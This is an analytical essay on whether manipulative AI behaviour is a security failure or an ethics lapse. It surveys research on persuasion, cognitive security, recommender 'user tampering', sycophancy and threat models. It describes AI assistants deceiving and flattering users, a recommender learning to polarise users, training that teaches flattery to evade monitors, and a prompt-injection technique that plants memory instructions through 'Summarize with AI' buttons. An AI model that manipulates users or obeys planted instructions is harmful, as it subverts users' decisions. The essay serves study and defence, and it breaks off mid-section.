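# Treating manipulative AI behavior as a security failure rather than an ethics lapse

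## What manipulation, security and ethics mean here

People ask AI systems for advice on money, health and what to buy, and a system can manipulate them by steering them with something other than good reasons, such as flattery, fear, an invented deadline or a hidden commercial aim. Writers on AI ethics often judge manipulation against values such as honesty and respect for autonomy. A smaller body of work borrows from computer security, which protects systems and data against people who want to misuse them, and treats manipulation as the breach of a rule that the system should have kept even under attack. Because the two groups look for the fault in different places, they propose different repairs.

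Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her choose travel insurance. The assistant recommends one insurer, compliments her on planning so carefully, and falsely warns that the price goes up at midnight. Before the conversation began, someone had placed an instruction in the text the assistant works from, telling it to favour this insurer and keep quiet about the instruction. The woman cannot see that text, and she buys the policy.

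An ethicist would say that the assistant, or the company behind it, used her as a means to a sale. The assistant lied about the deadline, hid whose interests the recommendation served, and bypassed her judgement when it owed her reasons. How serious this was depends on what she paid, whether the policy suits her, and how easily someone in her position could have seen through it. The remedy is for the company to take honesty more seriously in how it trains the assistant and in the deals it accepts.

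A security engineer reading the same log would start from the rule someone broke, perhaps that no third party may alter a recommendation without the user's knowledge. The engineer would ask who could write into the assistant's instructions, what they stood to gain, why no check caught the text going in or the false deadline going out, and how many other conversations the text reached. These questions matter whether or not the recommended policy suits the user. The engineer would then close the route the text came in by and test the fix by trying hard to reopen it.

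The engineer's account requires somebody to have written the rule down beforehand and decided who counts as authorised. This causes no trouble if a stranger planted the instruction on a web page that the assistant read. But if the instruction came from the provider, the company that builds or runs the assistant, then whoever broke the rule may also write the rules. An engineer who works only from the provider's own policy will then find nothing wrong, but an ethicist still could, because the ethicist's judgment doesn't depend on that policy.

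### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation influences people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. Rational persuasion influences them through facts and arguments they can examine and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation more exactly, using three conditions. First, the system communicates in a way likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Second, its output exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts for deciding quickly) or misrepresents information. Third, it does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making. Rationally persuasive output also meets the first condition, but it works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

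Because this definition uses the word "likely", output can be manipulative even if nobody fell for it and nobody meant it to be. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier paper but describes manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, which makes intent part of the definition again. Its experiments can be run without settling what a model intends. In a laboratory version of the insurance case, the researchers gave a model a covert goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and counted the manipulative cues in its replies. The model was able to shift participants' beliefs and behaviour.

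Several other kinds of influence lie close to manipulation, and ordinary speech runs them together.

| Form of influence | How it works | In the insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers facts and arguments that the person can examine and reject | The assistant compares the cover and price of five insurers |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning | It flatters her so that she stops comparing |
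| Deception, a special case of manipulation | Deliberately causes a false belief | It invents the midnight deadline |
| Coercion | Leaves the person only one acceptable option | It withholds her flight booking until she buys |
| Nudging | Rearranges the options without removing any | It ticks the insurer's box in advance |

Coercion is the easiest to separate from manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, observe that it leaves the victim's reasoning intact, because the person sees the one option left and rationally takes it. The border with nudging is much less clear. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as separate, yet El-Sayed and colleagues list default settings and decoy options among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. Carroll and colleagues mention organ-donation forms, where switching from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases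 registrations, largely because changing a default takes effort. A default that works because people never get round to thinking about it bypasses their reasoning. Calling it a nudge means that it is mild and perhaps benign, but it could still be manipulation.

Manipulation can rely entirely on true statements, so truth does not separate it from persuasion. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane describes real, recent crashes. El-Sayed and colleagues classify sound arguments in jargon the listener cannot follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Appeals to emotion are not a reliable sign of manipulation either. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet adds no information, yet most people don't see it as a trick. A fitness coach may also cite good medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session, so the label "manipulative"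 fits single moves in a conversation better than whole conversations. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify an assistant as manipulative or not.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is what manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning while it is happening, and outcome harm is the damage that follows from the resulting belief or action. A traveller manipulated into buying a good insurance policy suffers process harm but no outcome harm. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, as when an assistant argues soundly for a healthier diet and the user develops an eating disorder. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but that it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is against the person's interests.

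Focusing on the process is practical because outcomes vary from person to person, and before release testers can reliably observe only the model's behaviour. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. The focus on process also fits security thinking, in which a clerk who reads a stranger's medical file has breached its confidentiality even if nothing comes of it. But the reason for counting the process itself as a harm comes from moral philosophy. Both papers rely on the philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, one that in itself counts against an act even though other considerations may outweigh it. A security team that forbids manipulation regardless of its outcome therefore takes its rule from ethics and adds a way to enforce it.

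### Four marks, and the trouble with each

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on four characteristics: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when influencing people raises the reward a system receives in training. They make this precise with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows connect a system's decisions, the relevant facts of its environment and the quantity that training maximises. If a path runs from decision to reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state. For example, a recommender that earns reward for clicks over many weeks gains by making its users more predictable. However, drawing the right diagram for a real system is often guesswork, and a system may never act on an incentive it has. In the insurance case, the diagram might show no incentive,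 because the incentive is the insurer's commission rather than anything in the model's training.

Intent is harder still. Carroll and colleagues adopt an account in which a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A formal test from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner is met, roughly, if the system performed the action, had alternatives, and none of them had a higher expected utility given its own utilities and model of the world. Any such world model is implicit in a language model, so the test is difficult to run. But without any intent requirement, a system that once made a covert and harmful move by accident would count as a manipulator. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes imputing intent from the designers, the product or the user, or else relying on foreseeable effects,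 as negligence law does. This seems sensible for the woman buying insurance, because whoever wrote the hidden instruction clearly had intent, whether or not the model did.

Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, looks more promising. Carroll and colleagues think it is a likely prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they assent and coercion if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that guilt trips manipulate people openly. This seems right, since the traveller may notice that the assistant is flattering her and still lower her guard. Covertness is therefore more useful as evidence of manipulation than as a condition for it. Even that evidence is hard to collect, because asking people whether a system tried to influence them inclines them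 to say yes.

That leaves harm, which is difficult to define because it depends on values. A recent formula compares how a person fared with how she would have fared had the system not acted, and someone has to choose what "not acted" means. For a recommender, it could mean random suggestions, a competitor's product or no platform at all. People also change without any manipulation, often for the better, and a system that sets maths exercises has to change its pupils' beliefs to be useful. Some researchers would avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would make the maths tutor manipulative as well as the insurer.

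### The vocabulary of security and of ethics

Computer security begins with an *asset*, which is something worth protecting, such as the money in an online bank account. A *security policy* is a stated rule about what a system must not allow, no matter who attempts it. The bank's rule might be that only the account holder may move the money. A *security property* is a condition that the system must maintain even when someone is trying to break it. For example, transfers must still require the holder's approval when a thief sends forged requests. A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs protecting. The bank might plan for a thief who has the holder's phone but not the PIN, and decide that it can do little about one who threatens the holder with a knife.

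A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone break the policy, such as a password that the holder also uses on other sites. The *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker can act on the asset. Here it includes the login page, the password-reset e-mail and the telephone helpline, and each new convenience the bank offers tends to enlarge it.

The three classic aims of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the *CIA triad*. A snoop who reads a customer's bank balance breaches confidentiality, a thief who alters the payee on a transfer breaches integrity, and a gang that floods the bank's website until customers cannot log in breaches availability. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) reproduces a matching list of threats that the computer scientist Carl Landwehr gave in 1981: unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding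 of information. These acts are breaches only when they are unauthorised, so the bank's own clerk may read the balance. Landwehr also thought it meaningless to ask whether a system is secure without a precise definition of security, and he wanted the designer of each application to state the desired properties in advance.

Security, unlike reliability, assumes an opponent. In *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, Huang and Zhu (2023) put error and disturbance under reliability and reserve security for attacks. By that standard, an assistant that flatters everyone because its training went slightly wrong looks like an unreliable product. The whole approach of treating manipulative AI behavior as a security failure may depend on whether such an assistant belongs under security at all.

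An ethics-principle framework, by contrast, is typically a short list of general values, with commentary, that a company, professional body or government adopts to guide how people build and use AI. Typical values include respect for autonomy, honesty, fairness and the avoidance of harm. People apply the list by judging which values a practice affects, then weighing those values against one another and against the benefits. For example, according to the standard analysis in bioethics, which El-Sayed and colleagues cite, rational persuasion is always permissible because it appeals to people's capacity for reason and so respects them as agents. A principle like that applies to cases nobody foresaw, and it explains *why* the hidden instruction wrongs the traveller, which a security policy does not. But it gives an engineer much less to work with, because it does not identify an attacker or list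 places to inspect, and two careful people can apply it to the same conversation and disagree about whether anyone violated it.

### From minds as a way in to minds as an asset

Security engineers have long known that people are often the easiest way into a computer. For example, a con artist can trick an employee into revealing a password, then use it to log in. Here the employee's judgement is part of the attack surface, not the asset being protected. The idea that judgement might itself need protection developed gradually.

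An early step was an October 2000 newsletter essay in which the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2000) described semantic attacks, which target the way people assign meaning to content. He distinguished them from physical attacks on equipment and syntactic attacks on the operating logic of computers. He took the three terms from Martin Libicki, a writer on the future of warfare, who had in mind misinformation slipped in among software agents, and applied the idea to human readers. His example was a hoax from that August, when a press-release service distributed a forged announcement that the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned and that its earnings would need restating. The shares fell from $113 to $43 before the hoax was exposed, wiping out about $2.5 billion in market value for a few hours. "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people," Schneier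 wrote, and he doubted that digital signatures or authentication would be enough. The Emulex case supports that doubt less than it seems to, because the press-release service could have stopped the hoax by checking who had sent the e-mail.

George Cybenko, Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson of Dartmouth College discussed the same hoax in a magazine article, *Cognitive hacking* (2002), and expanded on it the following year. They call an attack autonomous if it runs entirely inside the machines, and cognitive if it cannot succeed unless users change their behaviour. In a companion paper, *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, they distinguish cognitive hacking, where the changed behaviour is the attacker's goal, from social engineering, where tricking a person is only a step towards a technical break-in.

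In many of the cases Cybenko and colleagues describe, nobody discloses, alters or withholds data without permission, so Landwehr's list does not apply. To treat these cases as security matters, they extended integrity from the data to the "overall user-information system", which includes the correctness of what the user learns from it. A man who uses his own website to lure visitors into fraudulent deals therefore counts as a cognitive hacker, although he has not broken into anything. His is the closest case in this early literature to a provider whose assistant works against its users. The broader definition also made it harder to exclude ordinary advertising. Cybenko and colleagues wanted to leave it out, but admitted that the line between advertising and posting false news to move a share price is hard to draw. Their standard was whether an activity violates the norms of communication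 or commerce, but it leaves engineers to find those norms elsewhere.

Others catalogued the attackers' methods. Terp (2019), in *Misinformation has Stages*, describes a working group that mapped information-security principles onto misinformation to give researchers and responders a common language. The result was AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques), which *AMITT Design Guide* presents as a taxonomy for "cognitive security offense and defence". According to the DISARM Foundation's *A brief history of DISARM*, AMITT's makers designed it to work alongside ATT&CK, the MITRE Corporation's catalogue of hackers' techniques. MITRE built a parallel version of AMITT, and the two merged into what is now called DISARM. It consists of a Red framework of ways to create disinformation and a Blue framework of countermeasures. The Foundation lists the EU's cybersecurity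 agency among the bodies that have endorsed DISARM for sharing threat information. The attacker in these catalogues is typically an organised campaign targeting the public, which is a different situation from one assistant talking to one user.

The phrase "cognitive security" had meanwhile spread through national-security circles, helped by Rand Waltzman's 2017 congressional testimony, as *Cognitive Hacking and the Evolution of Semantic Attacks* (2026) recounts. Writers did not agree on what it protected. Huang and Zhu are largely concerned with the users and operators of industrial and computer systems, whose minds need protecting because the plant depends on them. One of their main worries is an attacker who triggers so many false alarms that the operator misses a real one. A 2025 definition of the field, quoted in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling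 Framework* (2026), goes further and describes trusted boundaries within which "cognitive assets" are safe from unauthorised influence or access. According to the same paper, researchers still cannot say what it means for an individual or a team to be cognitively secure, which is a serious gap by Landwehr's standard.

Minds may not resemble computers closely enough for security concepts to apply to them. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (Schneier, 2026) praises a scheme by K. Melton that divides cognition into five layers. One layer interprets raw sensation before a person is conscious of it, which leaves what Melton calls a backdoor. Several readers were unconvinced, including one who said the metaphor was "doing a lot of unpaid labor" and another who worried that testing people for cognitive vulnerabilities can turn into manipulating them. The second objection is more serious. A security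 policy can forbid an assistant to invent deadlines without any theory of how the brain is built, but someone still has to test which tricks work on which people.

Later that month the idea reached a large machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* (2026) defines cognitive security as the protection of human cognitive processes from hazardous influence. It classifies the means of influence that generative AI already has and proposes a research programme in the terms of security engineering, with formal threat models, attacks that expose vulnerabilities, tests of countermeasures, and metrics for the effects on people's thinking. In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, Yin and Heng say their task force at Stanford preferred "security" to terms such as "cognitive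 liberty" and "mental privacy" because people can build these technologies with malicious intent or adapt them to harmful ends, and because the word's technical sense implies continuing attention to design, vulnerability and repair.

"Hazardous" is a wider term than Landwehr's "unauthorised". It covers the insurer's instruction even if the provider approved it, as well as flattery that no one ordered. It also requires someone to decide which influences are hazardous, whereas under the older definition the system's owner made that decision.

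## The argument for calling manipulation a security failure

The case for treating manipulation as a security failure rests on four premises:

1. Users have an interest in reaching their beliefs and choices by their own reasoning.
2. Someone can state a rule that separates permitted influence from forbidden influence.
3. An observer can recognise a breach of the rule without knowing what anyone intended.
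4. Someone other than the user can prevent breaches.

Therefore, when an assistant manipulates a user, somebody has failed to enforce a rule, whatever the assistant's maker meant.

The argument applies easily to the insurance case. The woman has an interest in comparing policies for herself. A rule could forbid invented deadlines, anyone with the insurer's price list could see that this deadline was false, and the provider could have stopped the message before she read it. If the argument is sound, the provider can't excuse itself by showing that it meant well.

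### An interest in one's own reasoning

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) trace this interest to autonomy, which they take to have two parts. An autonomous person can think a choice through and act on it, and on reflection she would endorse her reasons as her own. A countdown clock on a shopping page can damage both by cutting her thinking short and leading her to act on a reason she wouldn't endorse. Like El-Sayed and colleagues, they locate the harm in the process. If someone secretly steers a man into eating better, he is healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does.

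Others doubt that manipulation and autonomy are so closely connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) reports the philosopher Sarah Buss's argument that manipulators usually rely on their victims to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. She also thinks that a rational person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship involves much of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues in the same journal, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. On this view, only experiments can show whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

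These objections count against the claim that manipulation always destroys autonomy, but the premise is much weaker than that. The traveller can have an interest in weighing insurance policies without interference even if the interference leaves her autonomy intact, just as a patient can have an interest in keeping her medical file private even if a clerk reads it to no effect. Buss's courtship example does suggest that people willingly accept some interference, and a sensible rule would have to let them.

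### Writing the rule

One objection to the second premise is that the rule is just a moral judgement under another name. Whoever writes "no invented deadlines" has already decided that lying to customers is wrong, and calling the rule a security policy hides that decision.

Deciding what counts as manipulation takes an ethical judgement, but so does writing any security policy. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) defines a security policy as ruling out behaviour that "for one reason or another, has been deemed unacceptable", and the reason can be an ethical one. One of its examples, a policy for online shops, rules out cases where the customer pays and the seller doesn't provide the service, which is a judgement about fair dealing. A hospital that lets nurses but not porters read patients' files has likewise weighed privacy against care. The security approach moves the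 ethics into the specification, so that people argue about it once, beforehand, and engineers then enforce the result. The danger is that they will enforce a bad specification as reliably as a good one.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and it might seem that nobody can write the specification until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their accounts into three main families, which see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary cases. A rule against trickery would stop the false deadline but let the assistant nag the traveller until she gave in, and a rule against pressure would still allow quiet deception. A strict reading of "bypassing reason" covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, while a loose reading includes dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation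 as either trickery or pressure, but they then have to explain what the two have in common.

An engineer can do without the explanation. Schneider shows that several monitors, each of which watches a running program and halts it when it is about to break a rule, can together enforce all their rules. A provider could therefore keep a list of narrow prohibitions, with a check for each, and add to it as new tricks turn up. Some philosophers in Noggle's survey are comfortable with this sort of approach. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is a problem, and Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation. However, a list misses any trick that nobody has thought to include.

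Authorisation is a more difficult problem. The owner of a file can decide in advance who may read it, because she knows what she is granting. Influence is harder to authorise in advance, because people can't inspect an argument before hearing it, and some influence works only as long as they don't notice it. Users also want different things, and a fitness coach blunt enough for one would seem a bully to another. The permission may also be the product of manipulation. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so an assistant that charms a user into switching on a "persuasive mode" hasn't obtained valid permission. Computer security has a similar problem with malicious programs that trick people into granting them access.

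The authorisation problem is a strong objection to broad rules but a much weaker one to narrow rules. Hardly anyone would authorise invented deadlines or secret commissions, so a provider can forbid those for everybody. Rules about praise, guilt and fear would have to vary with the user and the occasion.

### Recognising a breach without reading minds

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. If they are right, an observer can't identify manipulation without knowing something about intentions. The usual counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be covert is an open guilt trip, which they regard as a failed attempt at a covert one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples.

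Intent is harder to leave out than covertness. An assistant has to list some insurer first, so it can't avoid influencing the traveller, and defenders of nudging sometimes infer that deliberate influence of this kind is harmless. Against this, Noggle's entry uses the example of a man on a crowded train who can't help bumping into people, but who takes advantage of the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The example is convincing, but it depends on intent, since the shove differs from the bumps in being deliberate.

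Some philosophers think a person can manipulate someone without fully intending to. For Marcia Baron, it is enough that someone aims to get her way and is reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with expensive gifts and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether the method shows the other person any reasons. On these views, if software tries out different screens and keeps whichever sells most, one could ask whether its designers took enough care, and use their test records to help answer that.

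A defender of the third premise can answer more simply that the rule doesn't have to match the concept of manipulation. An observer can check a deadline against the price list and test whether the order of insurers changes with the commission they pay. Intent becomes relevant afterwards, when someone has to decide whom to blame, just as a bank first establishes that a clerk read a customer's file and then asks why.

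However, some breaches don't show up in any single conversation. Schneider makes this point about rules that forbid secret information to leak from one part of a program to another. Whether it leaked in one run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, so a monitor that watches runs one at a time can't enforce exactly that rule. Similarly, the traveller's transcript might contain only accurate reasons for choosing the insurer, so testers would have to ask the same question with the hidden commission removed to find out whether it mattered. An observer doesn't need to know anyone's intentions, but may need access to the system.

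### Preventing breaches, and what it costs

Users can't easily protect themselves from influence they can't see. Susser and colleagues add that a warning isn't enough, because the user would also need to know who is influencing her, how and why. The provider can do more to protect users, since it trains the assistant, writes its standing instructions and can check its replies.

But the provider's fix may also remove persuasion that helps people. Schneider notes that when engineers can't enforce the rule they want, they can enforce a stricter one that implies it, but the stricter rule may also block behaviour that the original allowed. In the extreme case, they could prevent every violation by never letting the program run. A provider that can't tell scare tactics from fair warnings might suppress both, and its assistant would then fail to advise a man with chest pains to call an ambulance.

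Sometimes a threshold makes a rule checkable. No finite record can prove that a system will deny someone access *forever*, so engineers forbid delays beyond a fixed number of seconds instead. Similarly, a provider could replace "no nagging" with an arbitrary limit that a monitor can check, such as "no more than two reminders after a refusal".

"Prevent" is also too strong. Rescorla writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to eliminate misbehaviour by AI models, and that the best current practice is to expect it and limit the damage. The fourth premise is more plausible if it claims only that a provider can make breaches rarer and less harmful.

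Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion needs two additions. The first is a duty to enforce the rule, since being able to enforce it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. That duty is easy to accept for a company that profits from people's reliance on its assistant. The second addition matters more, and it seems to be an attacker. A restaurant that serves undercooked chicken has broken a rule that protects its customers, an inspector can establish this without asking what the cook intended, and the kitchen could have prevented it. Yet nobody calls this a security failure, apparently because no one attacked the customers or the restaurant.

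### Security without an attacker

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. They argue that an asset and a vulnerability are a security problem only if an adversary intends to do something harmful or unauthorised. One of their examples of a safety problem is an assistant that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and accidental flattery seems to be a similar kind of problem.

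The label matters because accidents and attacks call for different tools, as their example of a message from Alice to Bob shows. To detect errors from noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob can recompute to see whether anything changed. This doesn't work against Eve, who wants to alter the message, because she can compute a new checksum for her own version. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a provider that looks for an attacker behind accidental flattery may spend its money on the wrong tools.

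One reply is to define security without an adversary. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* defines cognitive security as the degree to which people rely on constructive, truthful information over other information when they make judgements. This is too broad, since a traveller who misreads a timetable would count as less secure. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, is narrower and describes systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". Rescorla says that safety and security are conventionally distinguished by whether the input is malicious, but that this distinction is not universal and is somewhat blurry. So the word "security" can cover accidents, but it doesn't follow that thinking about attackers helps to prevent them, and Alice's checksum gives us reason to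 doubt that it does.

Another reply is that an accident can reveal a weakness that an attacker could use, even if no one has attacked yet. An assistant that flatters people unprompted will probably also flatter them when a seller secretly instructs it to. Lin and colleagues accept a version of this argument, noting that attackers can exploit safety flaws such as predictable biases. But a bridge that collapses in a storm would also have collapsed under sabotage, and engineers still classify the collapse as a safety failure. The reply is persuasive only where someone has a reason to exploit the weakness, as sellers do when an assistant gives advice on purchases.

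One reply is that a trained system can behave like Eve, the eavesdropper in cryptography, without anyone intending it to. Unlike noise, which doesn't adapt to a checksum, the system can adapt to a monitor through training. If developers penalise the phrases that a monitor recognises as flattery, training may favour flattery that the monitor misses. Defences designed for an intelligent opponent then make sense even without one.

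### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) develop this idea for news recommenders that learn by trial and error to earn a reward, such as clicks. They call it "user tampering" when a system earns clicks by changing the user instead of finding articles that suit her.

They distinguish the opportunity to tamper from the fault itself. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can gain reward by affecting the user's interests. They define the fault by comparing two policies. A policy here is the system's way of choosing an action in each situation, not a security policy. The policy the system actually learned is π, and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system *exploits* tampering if the two policies choose different actions in at least one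 situation *s*, so that π(*s*) ≠ π′(*s*). This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions because the fault lies in what the system learned to do.

Researchers tested the idea on simulated users, who each received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. The researchers built in one way of changing users: showing partisan users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards.

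With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed left-wing articles to users who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and didn't try either approach with centrists because it couldn't polarise them. A much cruder method earned similar rewards by recommending at random for a third of the session and then sticking with the most successful source. The system therefore didn't need to tamper with users to do well, yet it arrived at the same tampering strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

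This shows that a strategy resembling manipulation can emerge without anyone wanting it. It offers little evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation. They don't offer a quick fix either. One option is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's existing tastes, so that changing those tastes doesn't increase its reward. But if she became interested in politics on her own, the model would be out of date and the system would keep political articles from her.

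The definition also fits assistants imperfectly. A good maths tutor's policy would differ from π′ too, so someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. The definition also misses flattery that is rewarded immediately. If a user already enjoys praise and gives it a high rating, training would produce a flatterer even if nothing the assistant said could change her. Under this definition, flattery is tampering only when it earns reward by changing her, perhaps by making her more dependent on the assistant next month.

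User tampering therefore answers the no-adversary objection for some unintended manipulation, but the objection still holds for accidents. An assistant that misstates a deadline through a random error is unreliable, and imagining an attacker doesn't help explain the error.

### Four kinds of failure

The four labels that people might attach to a manipulative assistant require different things to be true.

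| Label | What it means | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Security failure | Under pressure to break a stated rule, the system breaks it, although it was meant to withstand such pressure | Harm, or anyone's bad intent |
| Safety failure | The system causes harm that nobody intended | A stated rule |
| Ethics lapse | A person or organisation disregards something it owes the user, such as honesty or reasonable care | A stated rule, or harm |
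| Product defect | The product falls short of what its maker promised or buyers can reasonably expect | Wrongdoing by anyone |

"Pressure" here includes an attacker's efforts and training that rewards the breach. A breach without pressure may still expose a vulnerability. The safety definition follows Lin and colleagues. The definition of a defect is the everyday one, and courts apply their own tests. Several of these labels can apply to a single event.

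Suppose a man shows his assistant a plan to put his savings into a café, and the assistant calls the plan brilliant. Nobody at the provider wanted this, just as nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the flattery that led it to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained on human approval can gain by manipulating the people whose approval it is trained on. If raters prefer the warmer of two replies, training makes warm replies more likely, whether or not they are accurate.

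This is a security failure if the provider had a rule against changing an assessment to please the user and meant the rule to survive that kind of training. Without such a rule there was nothing to breach, which unfortunately gives providers a reason to write few rules. It becomes a safety failure if the man opens the café and loses his savings. Whether it is an ethics lapse depends on what the provider knew and how carefully it looked. A company that saw the flattery in its tests and released the assistant anyway deserves serious blame. The assistant is defective if the company sold it as a source of honest advice, but perhaps not if it was sold as a source of encouragement. Of the four labels, "safety failure" describes the man's loss most naturally, but "security failure" adds the useful requirement that the fix should hold up when training or a salesman pushes against it.

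The second case is a woman who wants to stop smoking and asks an assistant to make her feel guilty whenever she is tempted. Susser and colleagues might not count this as manipulation, since she knows what the assistant is doing and why. But guilt can still weaken her reasoning while she feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. His manipulation seems justified overall, but it would still have been better to find another way. The woman hadn't asked him to do this, so the assistant, which acts at the smoker's request, is easier to defend.

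A security engineer would treat the smoker's request as an authorisation whose exact terms matter. The smoker might allow the coach to use guilt but not lies, for ten minutes at a time, and only about cigarettes. It is hard to decide what the coach should do when she craves a cigarette at midnight and tells it to stop. Stopping at once would make it useless at the moment she wanted it for, but carrying on would override her present wishes in favour of earlier ones. A reasonable compromise is to let her choose the time limit in advance, along with a phrase that always ends the session, though this doesn't settle which of her wishes should count.

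Even a coach that stays within those limits could cause a safety failure if the guilt triggers depression. Offering the coach to people the provider knows are fragile would be an ethics lapse. She signed up for pressure, so a coach that refused to apply any would be defective, and a blanket ban on guilt would break the product. But if the coach uses the same guilt to make her renew her subscription, because its training rewarded renewals, it has gone beyond what she authorised, and that is a security failure even if she has quit smoking.

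## Threat models: who manipulates the user, and for what

Suppose the stop-smoking coach sends its user a guilt-laden message on the day her subscription runs out. A stranger may have planted an instruction to send it, the company may have wanted her to renew, or training may have rewarded renewals without anyone noticing. Conceivably, the model has some aim of its own. The message is the same in every case, but different people could stop it, and they would have to change different things.

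A threat model sets out these differences by identifying the attacker, the attacker's goal and access, and what needs protecting. For manipulation, it should also identify who can defend the user, because she often can't tell that she is being manipulated.

| Source | Actor and goal | Access | Interest to protect | Who is placed to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | A company, or anyone else, that wants the assistant to favour it | Text that the assistant reads or stores | Advice that no stranger has altered | The provider and, to a lesser degree, the user and her employer's security staff |
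| The provider | The company behind the assistant, which wants sales or more time in the app | Training, instructions, memory and screen design | Choosing, and leaving, for her own reasons | Regulators, outside researchers and staff who are willing to object |
| Nobody in particular | Training that rewards whatever users like | The model's habits, which form before release | An honest assessment | The provider, which controls training and testing |
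| The model itself | A model with an aim that its makers didn't give it | Whatever the assistant can say or do | Control over her own decisions | The provider, and services that check the assistant's requests |

In every row, the target is a person's decision. *When AI Persuades* (2026) calls this kind of threat model behavioural. Its attacker wants the user to accept a wrong answer, but can change only the explanation that accompanies the answer, not the answer itself or the options on the screen. In one scenario, a financial assistant's explanations pass through intermediate software that can rewrite them. An engineer who checked only whether the model's answers had changed would miss the attack.

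### An outsider works through the assistant

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported a marketing trick they call AI Recommendation Poisoning. A "Summarize with AI" button on a web page opens the reader's own assistant with a request already in the message box. On the pages Microsoft flagged, the request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Many assistants now keep memories between conversations. An assistant that stored that instruction would treat it as one of the reader's own preferences and might act on it weeks later, after the reader had forgotten the button.

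This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an assistant reads so that the assistant will follow them. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems already includes the version that targets the assistant's memory.

The researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts of this sort from 31 companies in 14 industries, including a company that sold security products. One prompt told the assistant to remember a planning service as the leading platform for events, and another named a financial blog as the place to go for cryptocurrency. The most blatant put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory. This took little skill, because free software generates the buttons. Its makers advertise it as a way to get more mentions from AI, much as firms have long tried to rank higher in search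 engines.

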